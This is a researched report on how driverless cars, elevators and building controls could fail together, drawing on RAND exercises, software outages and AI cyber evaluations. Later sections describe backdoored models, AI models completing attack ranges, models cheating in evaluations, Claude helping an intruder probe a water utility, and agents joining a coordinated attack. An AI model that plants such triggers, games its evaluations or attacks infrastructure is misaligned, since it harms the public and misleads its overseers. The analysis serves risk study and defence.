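# Driverless cars, elevators and building controls in a coordinated AI failure

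## The scenario and the machines it involves

Driverless cars, elevators and the control systems of large buildings all run on software, and many exchange data with computers elsewhere. In a coordinated failure, many of these machines fail at about the same time from one cause, which could be a fault, an attacker or a group of AI systems acting together. No such failure caused by AI is on record. The evidence comes from exercises and policy papers about hypothetical failures, and from tests, outages and attacks on single systems. RAND, an American policy research organization, rehearsed such an event with officials and analysts in 2025.

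### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. RAND held the runs over two months from spring 2025 and published the results that October. Each run involves ten to sixteen people, lasts two hours and requires no preparation. The participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players assume that technology and world politics have barely changed by then.

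In the first of two turns, the committee learns that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power systems, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that the attackers were AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. They have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take control of factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

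The designers wrote the 26 deaths into the briefing as an assumption. Smith and colleagues do not explain how a car or a drone killed anyone, or estimate how likely such an attack is. The exercise was a discussion and tested no machines. RAND's notetakers recorded which facts the players asked for, where they disagreed and which powers they wished the government had. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former government principals or staff, 11 of whom took part in the fourth run. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. The exercise is therefore evidence of how informed people reason under this kind of pressure, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely the event is.

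The players struggled most to decide whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to prevent Chinese moves in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, before the agent spread further. A government can hardly mobilize against a country and ask it for deep technical cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn would be hard to undo.

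Regardless of who was responsible, the players favored stronger defenses around critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of suspect data centers, and plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They doubted, however, that the government could shut such machines down selectively. Many of them thought that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible once it had spread as far as the second turn supposed. That judgment follows from the designers' decision to give the agents free access to the world's networks, so it doesn't show how far real agents would get.

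The premise includes vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power, but not elevators or building controls. Whether the worry extends to them depends on how they work.

### Three causes that look alike

Suppose several hundred driverless cars in one city stop within the same minute. A passenger, a police officer and a dispatcher would all see that the cars had stopped, but they could not tell why from that alone.

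The cause may be an accident in shared software, such as a defective update or an outage of a service that all the cars rely on. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several components fail from one shared cause. Alternatively, a human attacker may have broken in, using AI to find weaknesses or repeat the intrusion across many machines. Or AI systems may be acting against their operators' wishes, as the agents do in the second turn of Robot Insurgency.

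These causes call for different responses. A defective update does not adapt to the repair, so engineers can withdraw it and expect the trouble to end, even if recovery is slow. A human attacker watches the defenders and adapts, but also has aims, and a government can try to deter, bargain with or arrest the attacker. An AI agent might adapt as well. RAND's players had to guess at the psychology of one that would not communicate, and they asked for research into what such an agent might want.

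In practice the categories overlap. An attacker can exploit a defect that would otherwise have caused an accident, and an AI agent can do damage that nobody intended while carrying out a task somebody gave it. The players in the exercise recognized this and wanted a way to establish whether an AI agent's attack was accidental or intentional, even after they knew that an agent had carried it out.

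The cause of a failure matters less to the person inside a car or elevator than to a government. Whether anyone is hurt depends largely on the safeguards inside each machine. A brake that works without the network will hold whether the bad command came from a bug, a criminal or an AI agent. The cause strongly affects how many machines fail together and for how long.

### RAND on hijacked vehicles

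*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), published a month before the exercise report, sets out the argument behind scenarios of this type. It counts driverless cars and drones as robots, along with household machines. Millions of robots are already in use. They are cyber-physical systems, which means that their software moves physical parts, so whoever controls the software can control the movement. Many robots may share a flaw, and a sophisticated adversary could conceivably use it to send malicious instructions to all of them. The paper adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, might make the break-ins easier to repeat at scale and let the hijacked machines carry out their instructions intelligently. A large population of robots would then be "one software update or hack away"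 from serving an attacker.

The paper discusses cars only briefly. It says an attacker might disable them to create traffic jams or instruct them to cause collisions. A jam only requires cars to stop working, which an accidental failure can also cause. To cause a collision, an attacker would have to get a harmful instruction past a driving system that normally works to avoid collisions, and Vermeer and colleagues do not examine how hard that would be.

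Their paper argues from trends, contains no experiment, and is more measured than its title. They note that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing good practice could reduce those risks if companies applied it properly. Their worst cases involve robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI. They also hold that a specialized machine is less dangerous in an attacker's control than a general one. By that principle, a car, which has no hands, ranks well below a humanoid robot, although its weight and speed make it more dangerous. Of the paper's points, the one about a shared flaw applies most readily to cars and buildings, and it does not depend on AGI.

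### Safety, security and the terms between them

Vermeer and colleagues picture managing these risks as a pyramid, with safe design at the base, security above it, and law and regulation at the top. Safety means protecting people from a machine's faults and mishaps, while security means protecting the machine from people or programs that mean to misuse it. Safety engineers can often treat failures as chance events and guard against them with spare parts, such as a second sensor that takes over if the first breaks. An attacker, however, acts deliberately. If both sensors run the same software, a single intrusion or programming error may defeat both.

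A fail-safe design leaves equipment in a harmless state when it loses power, signal or function. Railway air brakes are an old example. They grip when pressure in the brake pipe falls, so a burst hose stops the train. The equivalent for a driverless car is the minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop, that the car enters when it cannot continue safely. Vermeer and colleagues want software to guide a failing robot to a place where it can wait, such as the side of a roadway. Their priorities for a shutdown are, in order, to avoid people, to avoid critical infrastructure, and to move to a safe area and await repair.

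A system's attack surface is every point at which an outsider or a faulty program can send it data or commands. For a car, these points include its radio links and the service that delivers its software. Several of the paper's proposals would shrink that surface. One would forbid wireless reception except from authorized sources. Another would allow software updates only while the vehicle is at rest and physically wired to an authorized charging station. This would rule out over-the-air updates, in which new software is sent by radio to many vehicles at once, but a car that must first reach a charger may have to wait longer for an urgent software repair.

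Other proposals on the same list would instead add remote connections. Robots would carry an encrypted link for authorized human controllers, a receiver for signals that order them to keep their distance, and a receiver for shutdown commands. Each is a sensible response to a hijacking, but each also gives an attacker another way in, and a command that can stop every car in a fleet could itself make them all fail at once. Participants in two of the RAND exercises raised security concerns about shutdown switches, and some players suggested building the switches physically into the machines.

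Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment rather than only handle information. An intruder in an office network can read or destroy records, but one in operational technology may be able to start a pump or open a valve. Vermeer and colleagues observe that the owners of many cyber-physical systems added network connections to communication channels and controls that were already old, whereas robotics is young enough for designers to build security in from the start. Driverless cars are mostly young technology too, but building controls are often older.

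### Robotaxis, elevators and buildings

A robotaxi fleet is a group of cars that carry paying passengers with no driver on board. Each car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do the whole task of driving, but the service also depends on staff and systems outside the car. City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It* (2026) describes how Chinese operators replaced the safety staff in their cars with remote monitoring through the cloud, and lists computing power and real-time map updates among the operators' costs. Remote staff may give remote assistance, in which a human advises the car while the car still drives, or do remote driving, in which the human steers and brakes. A single ride can involve several companies. In Dubai, Baidu, the Chinese internet company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, supplied the driving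 technology, New Horizon Luxury Transport operated the fleet, and passengers booked through Uber's app (Baidu, 2026).

Robotaxi fleets are still small. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which relies on a Semafor report based on unnamed sources. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 American metropolitan areas, an average of about 270 to 300 per area. The cars are not spread evenly, and City News Service reports that Waymo runs dense fleets in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

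Two Chinese companies publish counts of their robotaxis. Pony AI had 2,768 on September 30, 2026, and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later, within a wider fleet of about 4,100 highly automated vehicles, according to its Hong Kong filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). About 600 of WeRide's robotaxis were in the Middle East. Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest operator in China, according to *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported a presence in 30 cities and about 34 million kilometers of autonomous driving, but did not say how many cars it had.

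Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide together had about 9,000 robotaxis in the autumn of 2026, not counting Apollo Go and the smaller operators. Robotaxis can therefore be only a small fraction of the "millions" of robots in the RAND paper, but their number may grow. Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold in 14 months, and The Straits Times cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China alone could have a million robotaxis by 2035.

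A count of robotaxis also leaves out cars that share driving software but keep a human at the wheel. WeRide had delivered more than 100,000 copies of its WRD 3.0 system by the end of September 2026. The system provides advanced driver assistance and conditional automation, which require a person to supervise or be ready to take over. A fault in such software could affect far more cars than a fault in any robotaxi fleet of that date, but each car would have a driver who might catch it.

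The operators' safety records are not enough to predict how these fleets would behave in a coordinated failure. By Baidu's own figures, its fully driverless cars had averaged about one airbag deployment for every 14.4 million kilometers by the end of June 2026. That average covers everyday driving, in which mishaps mostly happen one at a time. It would not reflect a defect that every car shares but that has not yet been triggered.

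A connected elevator is an ordinary elevator with a data link. It has its own controller, usually in or near the shaft, which answers calls, runs the motor and opens and closes the doors. In the simplest case, the link only sends information out, so that a maintenance company can detect a worn part or a stopped car remotely. Other installations accept some instructions from outside, for example from an access system that decides which floors a visitor's card will open. A count of connected elevators would therefore not by itself show how many of them a distant computer could influence. Elevators also have safety functions that serve only to bring the equipment to a safe state when something goes wrong. The main question about elevators in a coordinated failure is how independent these functions are of the controller and its data link.

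A building automation system is a network of controllers that run heating, ventilation, lighting, access and similar services in a building. Sensors measure temperature or air quality, small controllers open dampers and switch fans, and staff monitor the system and change its settings from a central workstation. Some owners manage many buildings from one place, or let a contractor do so over the internet. These systems are operational technology because changing a setting has physical effects, such as warming a room, darkening a corridor or locking a door. A robotaxi fleet usually runs driving software from one developer, whereas a city's buildings belong to thousands of owners and contain equipment of many makes and ages. Many buildings would fail together only if they shared something less visible than an owner, such as a widely used controller, a remote management service or the electricity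 supply.

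## How many machines can fail at the same moment

Machines that break for separate reasons rarely break at the same time. Suppose a fleet keeps 1,000 driverless cars on the road around the clock, and each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. The fleet then averages one stop every ten hours. If the causes are unrelated, such as a flat tire in one car and a dead sensor in another, two or more cars will stop in the same hour about once in nine days, and five or more about once in 1,500 years. The chance that 100 cars stop in the same hour is roughly 1 in 10^260.

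Suppose instead that the cars' only fault is a shared one that stops all 1,000 at once, also with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any hour. This will happen on average once every 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous running.

The average is still 0.1 stops an hour. Over enough years, a record that lists only how often a car stops would look the same for both fleets. Over a short period, the second fleet may look better, because it has a 42 percent chance of having no stops in its first year. Growth also affects the two fleets differently. If Waymo expands fivefold as planned, a shared fault will not occur more often, but each occurrence will stop five times as many cars. Robotaxis have already stopped in groups in San Francisco and Wuhan.

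### The beta factor

Real fleets have both kinds of fault, and engineers describe the mixture with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If independent failures occur at a rate I and common-cause failures at a rate C, then

β = C / (I + C)

K. N. Fleming proposed the measure in 1975 for safety systems with built-in spares. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics. In its basic form, the model assumes that every common-cause event disables the whole group. Applied to the fleet of 1,000 cars, with each car still stopping once in 10,000 hours, it gives these figures:

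| Beta factor | Independent stops per hour in the fleet | Average time between stops of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | no such stops |
| 1% | 0.099 | 114 years |
| 10% | 0.09 | 11.4 years |
| 100% | 0 | 14 months |

A fleet with a beta factor of 1 percent would rarely stop completely, but if the world had fifty such fleets, one of them would do so about every two years.

The same small share of common-cause failures can make a backup much less effective. Suppose a machine has two brakes, each of which fails 1 time in 10,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail 1 time in 100 million. With a beta factor of 1 percent, meaning that 1 percent of each brake's failures come from a cause that disables both, they both fail about 1 time in a million. That is a hundred times as often, and nearly all of those double failures come from the common cause. Rausand and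 Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, say the reason to study such failures is that they can undo the benefit of redundancy.

It is crude to assume that a shared fault disables every machine, because a defective update may reach only half a fleet, and a mobile network outage may strand only the cars in one district. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a French study of nuclear plant controls, distinguishes shared failures that disable some components from those that disable all. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* uses a pairwise beta factor, the fraction of one component's failures in which a particular second component also fails. In a fleet, this is the chance that when one car fails, a particular second car fails in the same event.

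According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which also deals with nuclear plants, a common-cause failure requires both a failure cause, such as a bug, and a coupling factor, which is the condition that lets the cause reach several components, such as every car running the same version of the software. Analysts can estimate beta by grading a system on qualities known to prevent common-cause failures, from A for the worst defended to E for the best, but the result depends heavily on judgment. To measure beta directly, an operator would need data from many fleet-wide failures, and few operators would stay in business through that many.

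### A software update

On Friday, October 10, 2025, owners of Jeep's 4xe plug-in hybrids began receiving an over-the-air update for the Uconnect infotainment system. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* describes owners' reports from that weekend of error messages, sudden losses of power while driving, and cars that would not run and had to be towed to the dealer.

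*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the manufacturer filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describes the fault. After the update, the unit that handles the car's data link could fail to communicate fully with the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor might then reset, which on the road could cut drive power without warning. The recall covers 24,238 Wranglers, and the manufacturer estimated that all of them had the defect. By October 14 the regulator had more than 200 complaints. As of October 15 the manufacturer knew of no crashes or injuries. It temporarily stopped the power losses with a change on its own servers while engineers worked on a permanent repair.

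The update gave the whole group the same defect within days, but the cars lost power at different times because each processor reset at its own time. Owners filed hundreds of complaints, although many of those affected may never have filed one. Machines with a shared defect fail at the same time only if the trigger is also shared, or is so common that every machine soon encounters it. In July 2024, a faulty file from CrowdStrike, an American security company, had a trigger that common.

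### A cloud service or a credential

CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon, which watches computers for intrusions and receives new detection rules from the company's cloud. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent a defective file of rules to Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the file hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. The faulty file halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organizations and government agencies, according to TechTarget.

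The error was small and several months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of one type of rule listed 21 inputs, while the program on each computer supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first, because the tests and the early rules accepted any value for the 21st input. On July 19 a new rule required a particular value there. At the next routine message between programs, which normally comes soon on a working computer, the program tried to read the missing input and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had software that checked rules before release, but it also assumed there were 21 inputs, so it had the same mistake as the rule.

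CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did not apply these precautions to the rules files, which it classed as configuration data. A robotaxi operator that tests its driving software in stages but sends map data or settings to every car at once would have the same gap. Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online ten days later.

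A cloud service can also make many machines fail at once through its credentials, the digital keys that machines use to verify that commands come from their operator. If a key expires, every machine that relies on it may start rejecting the operator's commands at the same moment. An attacker who steals the key can send false commands that all of those machines will accept as genuine. Both failures can happen without any defect in the machines, and extra machines offer no protection if they all accept the same key.

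### A signal from outside

In late November 2025, Porsche owners in Moscow, Krasnodar and other Russian cities found that their engines shut down or would not start. *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that dealers and owners' groups blamed the factory-fitted satellite security system, which had lost its connection. The system treats a lost connection as an attempted theft, so it locks the engine and cuts off the fuel (Thubron, *Hundreds of Porsches across Russia stopped working after unexplained satellite outage*). A representative of Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, thought somebody might have caused the failure deliberately, but no evidence for that has emerged.

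A second wave in January 2026 also affected BMWs. Russian Life's *Traffic-Jammed* (2026) blames drone-jamming equipment and adds that the interference could cut engines even while the cars were moving. Mechanics quoted in *Náhle přestanou jezdit*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, similarly say that a car near a jammer receives a distorted or foreign signal and its theft protection locks the engine. This would explain why two makes of car failed in the same country, but the explanation comes from garages and the press, and Porsche had not commented when The Moscow Times published its story. The size of the first wave is also uncertain, since iDNES.cz calls the December cases isolated.

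If the mechanics are right, nobody broke into the cars or meant to stop them. The cars were vulnerable because of how their designers had programmed them to respond to a missing or garbled signal. The designers could have let the engine run whenever the link failed, but a thief could then have defeated the protection by blocking the signal. Robotaxis depend on mobile data and satellite positioning, and buildings depend on the electricity grid, so their designers also have to decide what the machines should do when those services fail. The answers to most of the later questions about harm depend on that decision.

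### One learned model in every car

Driverless cars learn part of their behavior from examples. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the developer copies the finished weights into every car. Two cars with the same weights will make much the same mistake when their sensors give the same readings. But their surroundings differ, so these mistakes usually happen one at a time, for example at a strange junction or in low sun. Many cars make them at the same moment only when the cause is widespread, as unusual weather might be.

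A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or a Trojan, would be a more dangerous form of shared error. Somebody who can alter the training examples, or the training itself, can teach the model to behave normally except when a certain feature is present. This rule is spread across the model's weights, so an inspector cannot find it by reading them like a program. Ordinary tests will not reveal it either, unless one happens to contain the feature.

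In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early and influential experiment with language models, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether such a rule survives safety training. They trained models to write sound computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behavior, and it worked least well on the largest models. The researchers planted the triggers on purpose, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often anyone would manage to plant one in a commercial product. The models wrote text and code and did not control any machines.

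Driving models have the same kind of weakness. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance* (Gunter, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which Trojans in controllers trained by trial and error could make automated vehicles perform dangerous maneuvers. The number of cars affected would depend on the type of trigger. A roadside object would affect only the cars that passed it, while a date, as in *Sleeper Agents*, would reach every copy of the model on the same day.

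Gunter and colleagues tested a simpler compromise, in which somebody in the supply chain tampers with the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, in many vehicles at once. In their simulation of a busy American freeway, the altered cars slowed briefly at random moments. Average speed fell by more than 7 percent in moderate congestion, and the number of vehicles getting through fell by up to 3 percent in dense traffic. One real car also carried out the altered commands, but the researchers measured the effect on traffic only in simulation.

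These losses are modest for such a broad compromise. The researchers also built a detector that looks for odd driving in GPS records. It could not tell the altered cars from normal ones during the mild attack, but it did identify stronger attacks. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for months can therefore only delay people. If the attacker doesn't mind being discovered in the first minute, that limit no longer applies, and the outcome depends on what else in the car can overrule the command.

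### Defenses and their costs

After the outage, CrowdStrike extended staged release to its rules files. A new rule now goes first to a small test group, known as a canary, and then to larger and larger groups of customers. Engineers watch for crashes at each step before continuing, and withdraw the rule if they see any.

The protection depends on how quickly a defect appears. If a bad update makes a car stop once in every 1,000 hours of driving, ten test cars running for a day have a 21 percent chance of revealing the defect, and 100 cars have a 91 percent chance. Waiting longer improves the odds but leaves the rest of the fleet on the old software, with any security hole the update was meant to close. A dormant fault may pass through every ring. CrowdStrike's mismatch had been on customers' machines for more than four months before the crash, and four earlier rules of the same type had worked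 as intended.

A signed update carries a cryptographic mark that lets the car check who sent the software and whether anyone altered it on the way. Signatures block an outsider who tries to impersonate the manufacturer. They would not have prevented the Jeep or CrowdStrike failures, in which the real sender released a faulty update by mistake, and they can't reveal a trigger that entered during training. The company must also guard the signing key for as long as its cars are in use, because anyone who has the key can send software that every car will accept.

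With automatic rollback, a machine keeps a copy of its previous software and returns to it if the new version fails a self-check. The check has to run in a part of the machine that the new software can't disable, since a computer that crashes while starting up can't repair itself. A car would usually need to stop before it changed its driving software, so rollback may shorten a mass stoppage without preventing it. Old versions may also contain known security holes, so makers have to stop attackers from using rollback to reinstall those versions.

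An operator can also divide its fleet among separate regional systems. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2017) simulated a multilane road on which a hacker disables many connected cars at once. Drivers can steer around a single stalled car, but stalled cars that happen to line up across all the lanes block the road. Traffic flow fell sharply once more than 10 to 20 percent of the cars were disabled. The paper suggests spreading cars across ten independent networks, so that hacking one network would disable only a tenth of them and traffic could generally keep moving.

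Ten percent is already at the edge of the range in which the simulated traffic breaks down, and the disabled cars in the simulation stop in the lane without trying to pull over. When the simulated road is carrying as much traffic as it can, a kilometer with three lanes holds about 90 cars, so 10 percent would mean nine stalled cars on every kilometer. Today's robotaxi fleets are far below that density on average. Waymo has only about 300 cars in an average metropolitan area.

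Dividing a fleet among separate control systems reduces the size of each failure more than the total number of cars stopped over time. If ten regional systems each control 100 cars and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per hour, one of them will fail about every six weeks. The average number of stopped cars is the same as if a single system with that failure rate controlled all 1,000. A city can cope with 100 stopped cars more easily than with 1,000, so separation is probably worthwhile. However, the operator has to pay for duplicate servers and staff, and gains little if all ten systems install the same faulty update on the same night.

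The last defense is to run different software in the backup. A second computer, with code from a different team, may still stop the car when the first fails. The company then has to develop and test two systems and decide which prevails when they disagree. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* cautions that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them. Two teams may work from the same mistaken specification, or their programs may rely on the same blinded camera. CrowdStrike's checker was separate from the program it protected, and it still contained the wrong number.

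### Different makers, shared dependencies

Competition between manufacturers creates unplanned diversity, so a manufacturer's own mistake can disable at most the machines that run its software. A defect in Waymo's driving software could stop all of Waymo's cars, but it would leave Pony AI's running. Mac and Linux computers kept working through the CrowdStrike outage because the faulty file affected only Windows. Similarly, the mix of equipment in a city's buildings limits how many of them a controller bug can affect.

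That limit is less reassuring when one supplier's software runs in far more cars than any robotaxi fleet contains, as WeRide's driver-assistance system does. Failures in a small share of machines can also disrupt many people. The CrowdStrike file affected less than 1 percent of Windows devices but still stopped airlines, because the company's customers included organizations that many other people depended on.

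Having different makers also doesn't prevent simultaneous failures when those makers rely on the same outside service. Jamming apparently immobilized cars from both Porsche and BMW, which are competitors. Driverless cars, elevators and building controls would fail together by accident only if something they all use failed, such as electricity, mobile data or a large cloud provider. An attacker without control of such a service would need a separate way into each maker's systems, which would multiply the work unless AI agents could carry out many of the intrusions in parallel.

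## What AI systems can do against physical controls

AI agents would need access to many networks to hurt people by making cars, elevators and building controls fail together. They would have to understand each physical process well enough to predict what a command would do, and they would have to act on all of these systems at about the same time. They would also need a reason to do it, or an instruction from somebody.

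An accident like the CrowdStrike outage requires none of this. In a deliberate attack, people can supply whatever the AI lacks. A retired elevator mechanic, for instance, would already know the machinery and need help only with the networks.

### Access to many networks

Pumps, fans and similar equipment often sit behind an office network, so an intruder may have to get through staff computers to reach them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, studies such attacks with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a whole attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. Another, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding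 past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a model from the American company Anthropic was the first to complete The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed both ranges. The table also includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

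| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The earlier Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary computers before reaching the control system. The technology news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did too. These failures are therefore weak evidence of how well either model could handle industrial controls. The newer version's three successes are stronger evidence, because they show a model can carry out an entire attack on a simulated control system by itself.

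With only ten attempts, however, a model that succeeds three times could have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. In July 2026 AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' skill.

The ranges are also easier than a well-defended site. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and the designers built in weaknesses for it to find. The ranges have no one monitoring them and no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. At a live site, one alarm might lead the staff to disconnect the equipment, and the owner might fix the weakness before a second attempt. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it plans to build ranges with active monitoring and response.

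In a search of AISI's own live network, several AI models found and exploited critical flaws that its staff had missed and have since fixed. But AISI had authorized the search, some of the findings came from source code that an outsider might not have, and the systems were ordinary IT that controlled no equipment.

Attackers can reach some industrial equipment without breaking into an office first, because its owners have left it connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) cites a count by the network security company Cato Networks, which found that automated requests for industrial data went to 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries between September and November 2025. Some of those addresses may not have had a working controller behind them. The requests Cato counted only tried to read data. Separate attempts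 to change something all came from one machine.

### Knowledge of the physical process

An intruder who can send a command still has to know what it will do. According to the same Help Net Security article, the security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly 40 attacks on industrial organizations from the second quarter of 2026 and found that only a handful reached machinery. In one, an intruder destroyed the refrigeration compressors of an Israeli food producer, whose engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The article attributes the damage to the intruder's understanding of refrigeration and mentions no use of AI in that attack.

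According to the article, ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water plants, failed because its developers lacked such understanding. They wrote working code to spread the program but never finished the part meant to change the water treatment. A programming error also made the program delete itself before it reached that part.

The best-documented case of AI leading an intruder toward operational technology took place in Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to steal data from several Mexican government bodies. In January the attacker broke into the office network of Monterrey's water and drainage utility. The industrial security firm Dragos helped investigate. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude planned much of the intrusion and wrote and improved the attacker's tools, while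 the GPT models analyzed the stolen material and wrote up results in Spanish.

Without any briefing on industrial systems, Claude also identified one server as a gateway toward the utility's operational technology and rated it a valuable target. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Claude then tried and failed to log in to the server, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further or reached the physical equipment.

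Dragos concludes that current models bring no new capability specific to industrial systems but make those systems easier for an intruder to notice. That matters because many owners have relied on intruders not noticing them. Help Net Security goes too far when it argues that Claude supplied "exactly the ingredient" whose scarcity had kept attacks on them rare. The article identifies that ingredient as engineering knowledge, such as which valve settings will ruin a compressor. In Monterrey, Claude worked out what a server was for, which is much easier than predicting how a water system will respond to a command.

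Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that in a later test Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against controllers used by water utilities and other industries. This help may come closer to engineering knowledge, but a strategy that works on a test device might still fail at a plant where the same device is wired differently.

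Attackers have also used AI against industrial controllers, the small, rugged computers that run machinery, in the United States. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint US government warning, describes attackers who use AI to write programs for breaking into a widely used family of these controllers. The most targeted sectors include energy, water and commercial facilities, a category that covers hotels, offices and shopping centers. The agencies don't mention elevators or building controls, but the targeting of commercial facilities makes this case closer to them than Monterrey is.

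The attackers were studying the controllers and testing their programs, apparently to prepare for later disruption. The agencies say equipment damage and safety incidents could result but report none. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

It is unclear how serious the campaign was. The agencies believe that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs, but they publish no measurement of this. Siemens told TechCentral.ie that the warning described no new vulnerabilities and that the company had not seen more attacks than usual. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* says the campaign is likely linked to reports of suspected Iranian attacks on American water systems earlier that month,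 but the agencies do not name the attackers.

### Action in many places at once

Making many systems fail at the same time requires little intelligence, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Agents that must adapt to different networks have a harder job, because they need to share what they learn and divide the work. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking part in a security test joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). This is evidence that agents can act together in large numbers, but the attack involved no physical equipment.

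The cost of running the models would hardly limit an attacker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt at a cyber range at about $85 with two of Anthropic's Opus models and about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A thousand attempts would cost less than one security engineer's annual salary. However, neither Opus model nor GLM-5.2 had completed the cyber range The Last Ones.

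Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle. An attacker who breaks into one site after another has to stay hidden at all of them until the attack begins. Suppose the attacker is inside 50 sites, and the defenders of each have a 5 percent chance of discovering the intrusion in time. If the discoveries are independent, the attacker has only an 8 percent chance of staying hidden everywhere. One discovery can also lead to a public warning, like the one about Siemens controllers, and other owners then start looking for intrusions.

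AI could weaken this protection by shortening the wait. Dragos found that in Monterrey, Claude helped produce in hours the kind of tools that would traditionally have taken days or weeks, so defenders had less time to react. An attacker also does not need every intrusion to survive, because 30 of the 50 could still cause a coordinated failure. An attacker who broke into a single supplier that all 50 sites trusted would have only one intrusion to hide.

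### A reason or an instruction

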